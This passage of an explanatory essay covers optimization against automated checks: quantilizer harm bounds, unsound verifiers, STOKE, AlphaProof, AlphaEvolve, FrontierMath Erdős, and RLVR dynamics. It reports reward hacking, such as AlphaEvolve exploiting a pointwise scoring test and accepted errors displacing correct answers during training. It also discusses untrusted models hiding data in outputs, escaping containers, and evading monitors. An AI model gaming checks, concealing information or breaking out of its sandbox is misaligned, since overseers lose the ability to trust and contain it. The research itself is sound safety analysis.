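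With light-tailed errors, the average true value of accepted outputs can grow without limit as the threshold rises. This happens if the error is independent of true value, its tail shrinks fast enough, and true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker assumptions that seem reasonable don't guarantee this result. In one counterexample, the grader makes errors only on middling outputs, and those errors average zero at every level of true value. Raising the threshold still drives the average true value of accepted outputs to zero, because large errors on middling outputs are more common than excellent outputs.

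Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models, scoring up to 30,000 random texts with each and 16,000 ordinary model-written texts with the larger one. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Light tails don't explain the fall in true quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, since whatever wrongly raises a reward model's score may also make an answer worse. They tested only two models, of up to about seven billion parameters, and searched a tiny fraction of possible texts, so the result is weak evidence about the graders that developers use now.

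Limiting the score to a fixed range, as a pass/fail verdict does, also removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program rewarded only within a fixed range may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### When passing is very hard

The problem's difficulty determines p, so developers can't choose p as they choose n. For a hard conjecture, perhaps one attempt in a billion passes. The divergence is then only 20.7 nats, but a harm the check doesn't cover can become a billion times as likely. If one ordinary output in a million is harmful, every accepted output could be harmful without exceeding the bound.

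In Carey's version of the guarantee, the worst-case value of an accepted output is B − k/p, where B is the value of a passing output before subtracting hidden harm, k is the average hidden harm of an ordinary draw, and p is the chance that a draw passes. This is positive only if k is less than pB. If p is one in a billion, an ordinary draw must do, on average, less than a billionth as much harm as a success does good. Few people could establish that about a language model. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from, and a model's ordinary samples are available but not trusted.

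For some goals the worst case is also plausible. In *The murderous shortcut*, Kwa (2024) considers a goal such as curing cancer, where perhaps most plans that meet the specification are unsafe. Choosing at random among successful plans would then usually select an unsafe one, so a quantilizer isn't enough. By contrast, it is hard to see how a harmful feature would help a proof of a theorem about prime numbers pass its check. With the same p, the bound is the same, but only the cancer plan gives much reason to expect harm near it.

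Dividing a hard problem into parts reduces some of the risk. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas (intermediate results), and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on each. Searching for the lemmas separately takes about 3,000 draws, while searching for all three at once takes about a billion. A harm contained in the proof of a single lemma can become at most 1,000 times as likely. But a harm that arises only from a particular combination of the three proofs can still become up to a billion times as likely.

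### Satisficing and ranking

The bound applies to a search that takes the first passing draw. A satisficer only has to reach a threshold, and it may find its output in any way. In the equation above, ln(1/p) is the pressure needed to pass, and KL(Q‖S) is any pressure the agent adds by preferring some passing outputs to others. An instruction to pass limits only the first term. Even if one ordinary draw in 100 would pass, an agent that always returns the same passing output, with a base probability of 10^−30, has made that output 10^30 times more likely. A satisficer can therefore still take an extreme action or build a maximizer.

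Fischer (2024) considers an extra preference of this kind in *How to safely use an optimizer*. He imagines a powerful system that people can query but not trust, which might answer a request for a good solution with one that it also chose for a purpose of its own. He proposes a way to get satisfactory outputs from such a system. In the comments, he accepts that the method suits only goals that most satisfactory outputs achieve without dangerous steps, such as freeing the system from its restrictions. He thinks all mild optimization shares this limitation.

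Ordinary engineering choices can add pressure too. Suppose one routine in 100 passes, and developers collect 1,000 passing routines and keep the fastest. The selected routine can be up to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, and the divergence can reach about 10.5 nats. Selecting for speed might favour routines that leak data through their running time, since code that takes the same time on every input is often slower. Ranking by elegance is riskier, because a learned grader would probably have to judge it.

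The developers could make speed part of the pass/fail check by requiring the routine to finish within two milliseconds. They could then take the first routine that meets both requirements, and the bound would hold with a smaller p. But they would have to fix the limit in advance, because if they lowered it after every success, they would be ranking by speed again.

The derivation also assumes that the base distribution stays fixed. A system that revises its failed attempts changes the distribution at every step, so no single p describes its search. Training a model on the verdicts changes the distribution more permanently, and may also change its mixture of right and wrong answers.

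### Wrong outputs that pass

With an unsound verifier, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on how hard the problem is. Let a be the chance that one draw is right and passes, and b the chance that one draw is wrong and passes. The pass rate p is a + b, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is b/(a + b). In the table, b stays at one in 100,000 while the problems get harder.

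| Chance that a draw is right and passes | Average draws until the first pass | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 91% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Only one in 1,000 of its acceptances is wrong on easy problems, but about ten in eleven are wrong on the hardest. Anyone who measured it on easy problems would therefore seriously overestimate how far to trust it on open ones.

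On the hardest problem, a search that continues after its first passing output collects about ten wrong outputs for each right one, whether it makes a million draws or a trillion. A larger budget makes the search more likely to return an output, but doesn't change the chance that the output is wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar problem for an agent that moves between states, some of which are corrupt, meaning the reward observed there is false. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Its average loss, relative to the best it could have done, approaches zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the whole. Two simpler ways of randomizing, which favour high rewards without a threshold, have no comparable guarantee. Random choice helps here because most of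 the high-reward states are genuine, and if most were corrupt, the agent would usually choose a corrupt one.

A second check can reduce the share of accepted outputs that are wrong if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it accepts every right output but only one in 1,000 of the wrong outputs that passed the first check. On the hardest problem in the table, the wrong share of accepted outputs falls from 91 percent to about 1 percent. If both checks use the same faulty library, the same wrong outputs may pass both, and the second check adds little.

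Developers can also try to measure b directly by running the search on statements they know to be false, where every acceptance is an error. If N draws produce no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/N. To get the wrong share down to 1 percent on the hardest problem, they would need b to be about one in 100 million, and confirming that takes around 300 million draws without an error. Even then, the verifier might accept wrong proofs of false statements more or less often than wrong proofs of the open problem.

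### Scores that need no limit

Some graded scores measure exactly what people want. *When can optimization be done safely* gives the example of statisticians fitting a line to data points. They can let an optimizer find the best line because they understand what it is minimizing. If the score always equals the true value, the error X is zero, and choosing the highest score also chooses the highest value.

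Suppose engineers want the smallest guaranteed limit on the rounding error of a program they have already written. Each candidate is a number with a machine-checked proof that the error never exceeds it. A smaller proved number is always better, and a number that is too small has no valid proof, so the search can run as long as the engineers want, provided the proof checker is sound.

Sorting networks are another example. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. A well-known theorem guarantees that a network which sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, so a program checking a network with 16 positions has to try only 65,536 inputs. If the engineers want the network with the fewest steps, they can score every network that passes the test by its number of steps.

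The output is also just a list of comparisons, with no comments or extra code where a flaw could hide, so it leaves little room for harm that the check doesn't cover. But if the engineers also want many comparisons to run at the same time, the step count is again only a proxy for what they want, and a search for the shortest network might return one that performs badly on parallel hardware.

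## Systems that generate broadly and check strictly

Several working systems already pair a hard search with an automatic check. Four questions describe how each one works: what proposes the candidates, what checks them, what information goes back to the proposer, and how much search the developers paid for. The table answers them for four examples. STOKE, built at Stanford University, rewrites short pieces of machine code so that they run faster. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in Lean, and AlphaEvolve, from the same company, improves computer programs. In FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 open conjectures, language models write Lean proofs on a fixed budget. (A TPU is a chip that Google designs for AI work.)

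| System | What proposes | What checks | What goes back | Search spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOKE | Random edits to machine code | Tests, then a proof of equivalence | A count of wrong output bits, and inputs that exposed errors | Two phases of 30 minutes on 40 dual-core machines |
| AlphaProof | A neural network guiding a tree search | Lean's kernel | Whether each attempt ended in a proof, a disproof or a timeout | About 80,000 TPU-days of training, then up to hundreds of TPU-days on a hard problem |
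| AlphaEvolve | Language models editing a program | A scoring program written by the user | Scores, along with earlier programs | Thousands of model samples, with up to about 100 compute-hours to score one candidate |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A language model with programming tools | Comparator | Lean's response to each draft | Up to $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |

The third column matters most for the rule. STOKE, AlphaProof and FrontierMath Erdős accept a result only when there is a proof. AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores well, and whether a high score is conclusive depends on the user's scoring code.

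### STOKE

A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, improves its output through many small changes. Superoptimizers look for the best possible code instead. An early one tried every sequence of instructions, shortest first, which limited it to sequences of about 12 instructions drawn from a set of 10 to 15. The processors that STOKE targets have nearly 400 instructions.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which searches by making random edits to a program instead of trying every possible program. The edits include swapping two instructions, changing the register that an instruction reads, and replacing an instruction with a random one. STOKE keeps every edit that improves the score and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, so that the search can escape dead ends.

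Proving after every edit that the new code matches the original would take too long, because STOKE could complete fewer than 100 such proofs a second. It could run nearly 500,000 tests a second, so it runs each candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. Only a candidate with no wrong bits goes to the validator, which uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state would make the two programs give different results. If one exists, STOKE adds it to the tests, so later candidates are checked against it too.

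The count of wrong bits is sometimes a bad proxy for correctness. One benchmark asks for code that rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right and scores almost perfectly. STOKE's search from a random starting point failed on this benchmark and on two others with a similar problem. The validator would reject the zero program, so the bad proxy only wasted search time.

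Because STOKE ends with a proof, its developers could loosen the proxy score that guides the search, giving nearly full credit for a correct value in the wrong register. On one task, the search with the looser score found a program that passed every test, while the search with the strict score did only slightly better than random guessing in the same time. STOKE also uses a rough estimate of speed during the search, adding up typical times for a program's instructions and ignoring the processor's ability to run several at once. At the end it times the best candidates and returns the fastest.

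STOKE was given 116 lines of unoptimized arithmetic code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. It found an 11-instruction routine that ran 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's fully optimized output and slightly faster than code written by experts. The compiler had split one large multiplication into four smaller ones, while STOKE used a single instruction for the whole multiplication. No series of small improvements leads from the compiler's version to STOKE's, so the search had to build the routine from random instructions.

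The validator handles only code without loops. On a program that walks through a linked list, STOKE could improve only the body of the loop, and the result was slower than the compiler's. The validator also treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that gives equal results for equal inputs. This can't make it accept a wrong program, but it can make it reject a correct one, such as code that replaces multiplying a number by two with adding the number to itself. The validator's correctness also depends on the assumption that code refers to its temporary storage only in a simple, fixed way.

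*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) replaced STOKE's fixed edit probabilities with learned ones to find better programs within the same search budget. The learned probabilities affect how quickly the search succeeds. The paper also describes running the search with tests alone, which only partially define correctness, so without a proof the search can return incorrect programs.

### AlphaProof

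*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which has a much stronger proposer. A Lean proof is usually built from tactics, small commands that each transform what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter neural network takes the current state of a proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to solve them all.

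The developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Most of its ability came from the next stage. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs and disproofs it found.

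Many of the translations may have been wrong, but this did little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the network can try to prove or disprove, and the kernel checks the result just as strictly. Accurate translation matters when the goal is to solve the original problem, as it was for the test problems, which experts had formalized by hand.

On two sets of competition problems, raising AlphaProof's search budget from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem increased the share solved by more than ten percentage points. The developers then had AlphaProof generate variants of each unsolved problem, including simpler and more general ones, and train on them, which added another 15 points. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest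 of the contest. It needed days of computation, far more time than the contestants had.

Practising on variants of a problem until the system solves the original is very strong optimization, and it also changes the base distribution, so the earlier bound on harm doesn't apply, though the guarantee of correctness still holds.

AlphaProof's training also mildly favours shorter valid proofs, because the system loses one point for every tactic it uses. This optimizes for more than validity, but proof length is easy to measure exactly, and short proofs seem unlikely to do harm in a system that writes only Lean tactics.

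### AlphaEvolve

Mathematicians and engineers often want the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the fastest schedule, and have no theorem to prove about it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) built AlphaEvolve, a system for problems where a program can score the candidates.

AlphaEvolve starts from a program supplied by the user, who also marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. It keeps a database of programs. In each round it selects some, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally suggest better ones. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

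Often the program is itself a search method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and scored the program by the quality of the object it found. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

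The model proposing solutions didn't always have to be especially good. On one problem about functions, the cheapest way to beat the best published bound was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. Some runs that included weaker models did better than runs that used only the strongest, possibly because the weaker ones suggested different approaches. On a harder problem, the small model failed to find the more elaborate constructions. Human advice also made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as the prompt mentioned that they were possible.

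For some tasks, a check can establish that a result is correct and achieves the goal. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices with complex entries. Anyone can confirm that it works by expanding its 48 products using exact arithmetic and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. The number of multiplications is also exactly what the researchers wanted to lower.

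Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. They write that automatic evaluation lets the system avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. This is true only if the scoring function is correct, and users write a new one for nearly every problem. Users may also add scores from a language model for qualities such as simplicity, so that part of the evaluation relies on a learned grader.

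### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the problem setup instead of finding real solutions. They attribute this to scoring programs that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, and to setups that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

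For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the scoring program tests it only at 101 evenly spaced points. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all of those points, yet it is negative everywhere else. A person is unlikely to submit it by accident. But a search that scores higher when the function goes negative will keep edits that move the negative values between the test points, so it can end up with something similar without any intent to cheat.

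A sound repair needs a limit on how fast the function can change, because a finer grid only makes the gaps smaller. Suppose the function's slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of a tested point, so the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at that point. If the program accepts a function only when every tested value is at least Lh/2, no accepted function is negative anywhere. In the example, L is about 314 and h is 0.01, so each tested value would have to be at least 1.57, and the function fails because its tested values are all zero.

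This repair is incomplete because it also rejects good functions that touch zero. Another option is to require the search to write each function as a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so the scoring program doesn't need to check for negative values. A sum of squares can equal zero, so this option doesn't reject functions that touch zero.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that, in general, users need carefully designed and robust scoring programs. The search sometimes led to valid but trivial solutions, and the researchers say that designing the scoring program to avoid them is essential for finding anything new.

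For some results, the researchers added a stronger check after the search. One problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space where coordinates are remainders after division by a prime number p. They scored each construction on many large primes, which gave evidence about all primes but no proof for the untested ones. They then gave promising constructions to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which looked for a proof and an exact formula for the size of the set. They had more confidence in the proof if the formula matched the sizes they had computed for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, AlphaProof turned the argument into a complete Lean proof.

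This procedure did not work in four dimensions because Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The researchers checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand, so a kernel certified only some of the search's results.

A scoring function can also be correct but useless as a guide. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, an obvious score is the number that touch. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which rewards moving them closer before any of them touch. STOKE counts wrong bits for the same reason. A smooth proxy can guide the search while an exact test decides what to accept, but in AlphaEvolve the same function often does both jobs, so an error in it can lead the system to accept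 a wrong result.

Writing a good scoring function may take much longer than the search itself. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to discover the hidden constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions. The estimates may differ because the first covers only the initial setup, while the second includes learning from failed runs how the problem should have been defined.

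### Open problems on a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős tests how far strong search gets when only a complete proof counts. The model works alone and offline with Lean, mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers. It can keep revising a proof until it succeeds or reaches a limit of $300 or 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of its 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

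Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, the benchmark used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This let Astra spend more than other models, and its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1, which Erdős first raised in 1931. They acknowledge that Astra might have behaved differently if it had been told its true budget.

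They then ran more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, spending over $220,000 in all, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
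| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none produced an accepted proof. A flawed verifier does worst on the hardest problems, so if Comparator were easy to fool, it would probably have accepted some false proofs here. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Comparator has no flaws.

In a first, superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The check accepted all ten, and nothing in the benchmark favoured one valid argument over another.

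Having to write everything in Lean may have lowered the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier solution to a different Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The benchmark also depends on its Lean statements being correct. Fifty came from an existing public collection, and AI systems translated the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI says its staff are not Lean experts, and it was seeking further review.

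By October 29, 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures had been solved, according to its running list, which has been kept up to date since Adamczewski and Bloom published their paper. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 don't amount to a benchmark score of 25 percent, because they include solutions found outside the benchmark with budgets that may have been much larger. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the solutions in training, because the latest published training cutoff was June 2026.

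### What the check leaves out

In the systems that end in a proof, people don't have to trust the proposer to know that a result is correct. STOKE's edits are random, AlphaProof trained on problems that may have been badly translated, and FrontierMath Erdős is designed on the assumption that any model might cheat. An accepted result still establishes only the statement that the check covers.

Problem 74 is an example. Suppose every finite part of a network can be coloured with two colours, so that no linked points match, after deleting a few links. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted links grows with the size of the part. Astra's Lean proof shows that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. The argument also appears to give a specific rate that is slow enough, but the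 formal statement is only that some such rate exists. The more precise claim, which mathematicians may care about more, has no certificate yet.

A count of solved problems can also hide differences between statements. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine formal statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several mathematical meanings. The agent disproved the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

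In software, the behavior a check doesn't cover can be dangerous. STOKE compares only the outputs that the surrounding program will use, so a routine could leave a secret key in a register that nobody is supposed to read and still count as equivalent. Random edits would introduce such a flaw only by accident, but an untrusted AI system proposing the edits might do it deliberately.

Proof files can also carry hidden information in comments, the names of intermediate results and the choice among valid arguments, and none of this would make a kernel reject the proof. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping as little of the output as possible. When AlphaEvolve finds a packing, its users can keep the list of coordinates and discard the program that found it. They can't do this with the scheduling method it wrote for Google's data centres, because they need the program itself. A good score shows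 only how the method performed in the evaluation, so the rest of its behaviour needs separate review.

The check also doesn't cover what the proposer does during the search. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model can run any command inside its container, and Comparator checks only the file the model submits. A model could try to break out of the container during its 72 hours and still submit a valid proof, so the container has to keep the model from affecting anything outside it.

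People may also lack the time to understand what the check has accepted. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's five results are correct, but describe their own explanations as placeholders until mathematicians have properly understood the arguments. Unread work is a more serious problem when there is no formal proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI systems have also checked and no human will ever read.

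## What training on pass/fail rewards does to a model

Drawing samples until one passes doesn't change the model, so the share of wrong outputs among those that pass stays fixed. It also makes no output more than 1/p times as likely, where p is the chance that a sample passes. Each training update changes the model that produces the next outputs, so the share of wrong outputs among those that pass can grow, and the 1/p limit no longer holds.

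### How RLVR works

RLVR starts from a model that can already solve some problems. In each round the developers give it a few problems, and it writes several answers to each. A verifier gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely, and the adjusted model writes the answers for the next round.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm for training on pass/fail rewards. GRPO scores each answer against a group of answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer scores about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Based on these scores, the update makes the passing answers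 more likely and the failing ones less likely.

If all eight attempts pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw this when they trained a model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. In one run they rewarded only the right decision, which the model almost always gave from the start, so 137 of the 150 updates carried no learning signal and the explanations did not improve.

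### Why the commoner answer gains

All passing answers to a problem earn the same reward, so a model that always gives the same passing answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different passing answers.

Pass/fail rewards score all correct answers equally, but training still favors the ones the model already gives more often. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that these answers appear more often among the samples, so they receive more of the updates that raise an answer's probability. They show that the expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities at each update is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. The more common answer therefore pulls further ahead, and does so faster as the gap widens.

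Rare answers can disappear this way. If the model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts and each round draws 16 samples, the answer has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in a round. In the other rounds it isn't reinforced, and it loses probability as the answers that did appear gain. Lochab and colleagues simulated a small model with three correct outputs, and the output that started with the highest probability ended up with most of it. When all three started equal, chance differences in the samples decided which one became dominant.

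If the verifier is sound, the answer that training favors is at least correct, but the model's answers become less varied. Dymetman cites growing evidence that RLVR models are right more often on a single attempt but solve fewer problems when they get many attempts, sometimes fewer than the original model. Training may favor a wrong answer if the verifier is unsound.

### A run with three outputs

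Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how training affects wrong answers that pass the verifier. They divide a model's outputs into three groups: correct outputs, with total probability p_G; wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which they call hacks, with total probability p_H; and outputs that the verifier rejects. The pass rate p = p_G + p_H is also the average reward, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is q = p_H/p. For simplicity, they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps.

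The simplest case has one output in each group. The model gives each output an adjustable score θ, and an output's probability is e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all three, a rule known as softmax. Raising the correct output's score slightly increases its own probability at the rate p_G(1 − p_G) and reduces the accepted error's probability at the rate p_G × p_H. The pass rate therefore rises at the rate p_G(1 − p), and training raises that score in the same proportion. By the same calculation, it raises the accepted error's score at the rate p_H(1 − p). The log-odds of the accepted error against the correct output, ln(p_H/p_G), equal the difference between the two scores, so they change at the rate

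(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

When the correct output and an error both pass the check, whichever is more common at the start becomes increasingly common relative to the other for as long as training continues.

Suppose the model starts with a 20 percent chance of giving the correct output, a 30 percent chance of giving a wrong output that passes the check, and a 50 percent chance of giving an output that fails it. Suppose also that each update changes the scores by a tenth of the gradient.

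| Updates (approximate) | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| 55 | 28.1% | 56.3% | 15.6% | 67% |
| 145 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| 515 | 18.5% | 80.2% | 1.3% | 81% |

The average reward rises throughout, from 0.50 to 0.99. Developers who watched only the reward would see steady progress, but correctness peaks at about 28 percent and then falls below its starting point. Sampling from the untrained model until an output passed would have returned the correct output 40 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent after 515 updates. The accepted error has become 2.7 times as likely, although 1/p was only 2 at the start. With further training, the error's share of outputs would keep rising slowly towards 100 percent.

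If the correct output had started at 30 percent and the accepted error at 20 percent, the two columns would be swapped, and training would have raised correctness to 80 percent. Under these assumptions, a flawed verifier can still be useful if the model initially produces correct outputs more often than wrong ones that pass.

However, the outcome depends on how common each individual output is. Suppose ten different correct outputs have a probability of 3 percent each, for a total of 30 percent, while a single accepted error has 20 percent. The same calculation gives a rate of (1 − p)(0.20 − 0.03), so the error gains even though correct outputs are more common in total. A shortcut that always looks the same could therefore overtake correct solutions that vary. The effect should be less clean in real language models, because similar answers depend on the same parameters and raising the probability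 of one also raises that of the others. Moya and colleagues present the softmax case as an illustration and don't claim that every neural network behaves this way.

The calculation assumes only that two kinds of output earn the same reward, so it also applies to a sound verifier that ignores some property. For example, if a verifier checks only that a routine sorts correctly, a correct routine that leaks data through its running time can take the place of the accepted error in the table. Training could then make leaks more common even though every accepted routine sorts correctly.

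### When reward rises while correctness falls

For models of any size, correctness is p(1 − q), the pass rate times the correct share of what passes. Training that raises the pass rate adds correct outputs, and a growing wrong share removes them. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change, correctness falls whenever

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′.

For example, suppose the pass rate is 80 percent and 30 percent of passing outputs are wrong, so that 56 percent of all outputs are correct. If the pass rate then rises by one percentage point and the wrong share by two, correctness falls to about 55 percent. Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, reward hacking occurs exactly when this inequality holds at some point in training. By reward hacking they mean that a later version of the model earns a higher reward than an earlier one but is correct less often.

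They then trace the growth of the wrong share to two forces. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. The log-odds of accepted errors against correct outputs change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²],

where G, H and N stand for correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, and the dot product is positive when two directions broadly agree.

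The term with q is hack bias. Accepted errors also earn reward, so they help determine the direction of each update, and their influence grows with their share of the outputs that pass. The term is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger share of errors strengthens the term's upward push on that share.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose a model is learning to write programs that pass a known set of tests. Close attention to the tests' expected results may be more common when the model writes correct programs than when it writes rejected ones, and more common still when it writes programs that just store those results. Training that strengthens this habit would then favour the programs that store results most. Leakage can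 also be negative, and the wrong share shrinks if leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias. In the three-output case, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the wrong share grows once accepted errors make up more than half of what passes.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could compute every probability exactly. Two thirds of outputs passed at the start. When 10 percent of those were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. With 30 percent wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell throughout. Accepted errors can therefore displace correct outputs without being in the majority, unlike in the three-output case.

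The simulation also showed that the rejected outputs affect whether correctness rises or falls during training. Moya and colleagues kept the starting wrong share at 30 percent, which gave a hack bias of 1.2, and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. Correctness fell almost from the start when the initial leakage was +1, rose and then fell when it was −1, and rose for the whole run when it was −3. So developers can't predict from their verifier's error rate alone whether training will make the errors more common.

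### What the training record can't reveal

Developers keep detailed records of training, including every prompt, answer, verdict and update. Moya and colleagues prove that such records alone can't guarantee that anyone will notice when wrong answers have passed, identify them, or reduce their number without also reducing correct answers.

In the softmax example, two outputs, A and B, pass. It may be that only A is correct, only B is correct, or both are. The verifier accepts both outputs in all three cases, so the model receives the same rewards and updates, and the record is the same.

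- **Detection.** A monitor that reads only this record raises an alarm equally often whether B is wrong or both outputs are correct. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification.** Even if somebody tells the monitor that errors exist, any verdict it gives on B is wrong in one of the two remaining cases. In at least one of them, it errs at least half the time.
- **Selective reduction.** A training rule that pushes B down removes errors if B is wrong, but removes correct answers if A is wrong. No rule that uses only the record can reduce errors and preserve correct answers in both cases.

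Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because they would also be the same in every case.

These results assume that the verifier, the problems and the standard of correctness stay fixed. They also assume that any labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or incorrect is possible, which is a strong assumption. A programmer who reads a "sorting routine" made of stored answers can see that it doesn't sort, which rules out any labelling that counts it as correct. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor can succeed on a particular task for this reason, but they rule out a general method that uses only the verdicts.

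Developers who know how often a verifier makes mistakes can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a verifier that makes mistakes at random, whatever the answer contains. Suppose it accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the reward still favours right answers. If developers replace a reward of 1 with (1 − 0.1)/0.7, about 1.29, and a reward of 0 with −0.1/0.7, about −0.14, right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. In GRPO, they have to make this correction after the step that rescales rewards within a group, because that step would cancel it.

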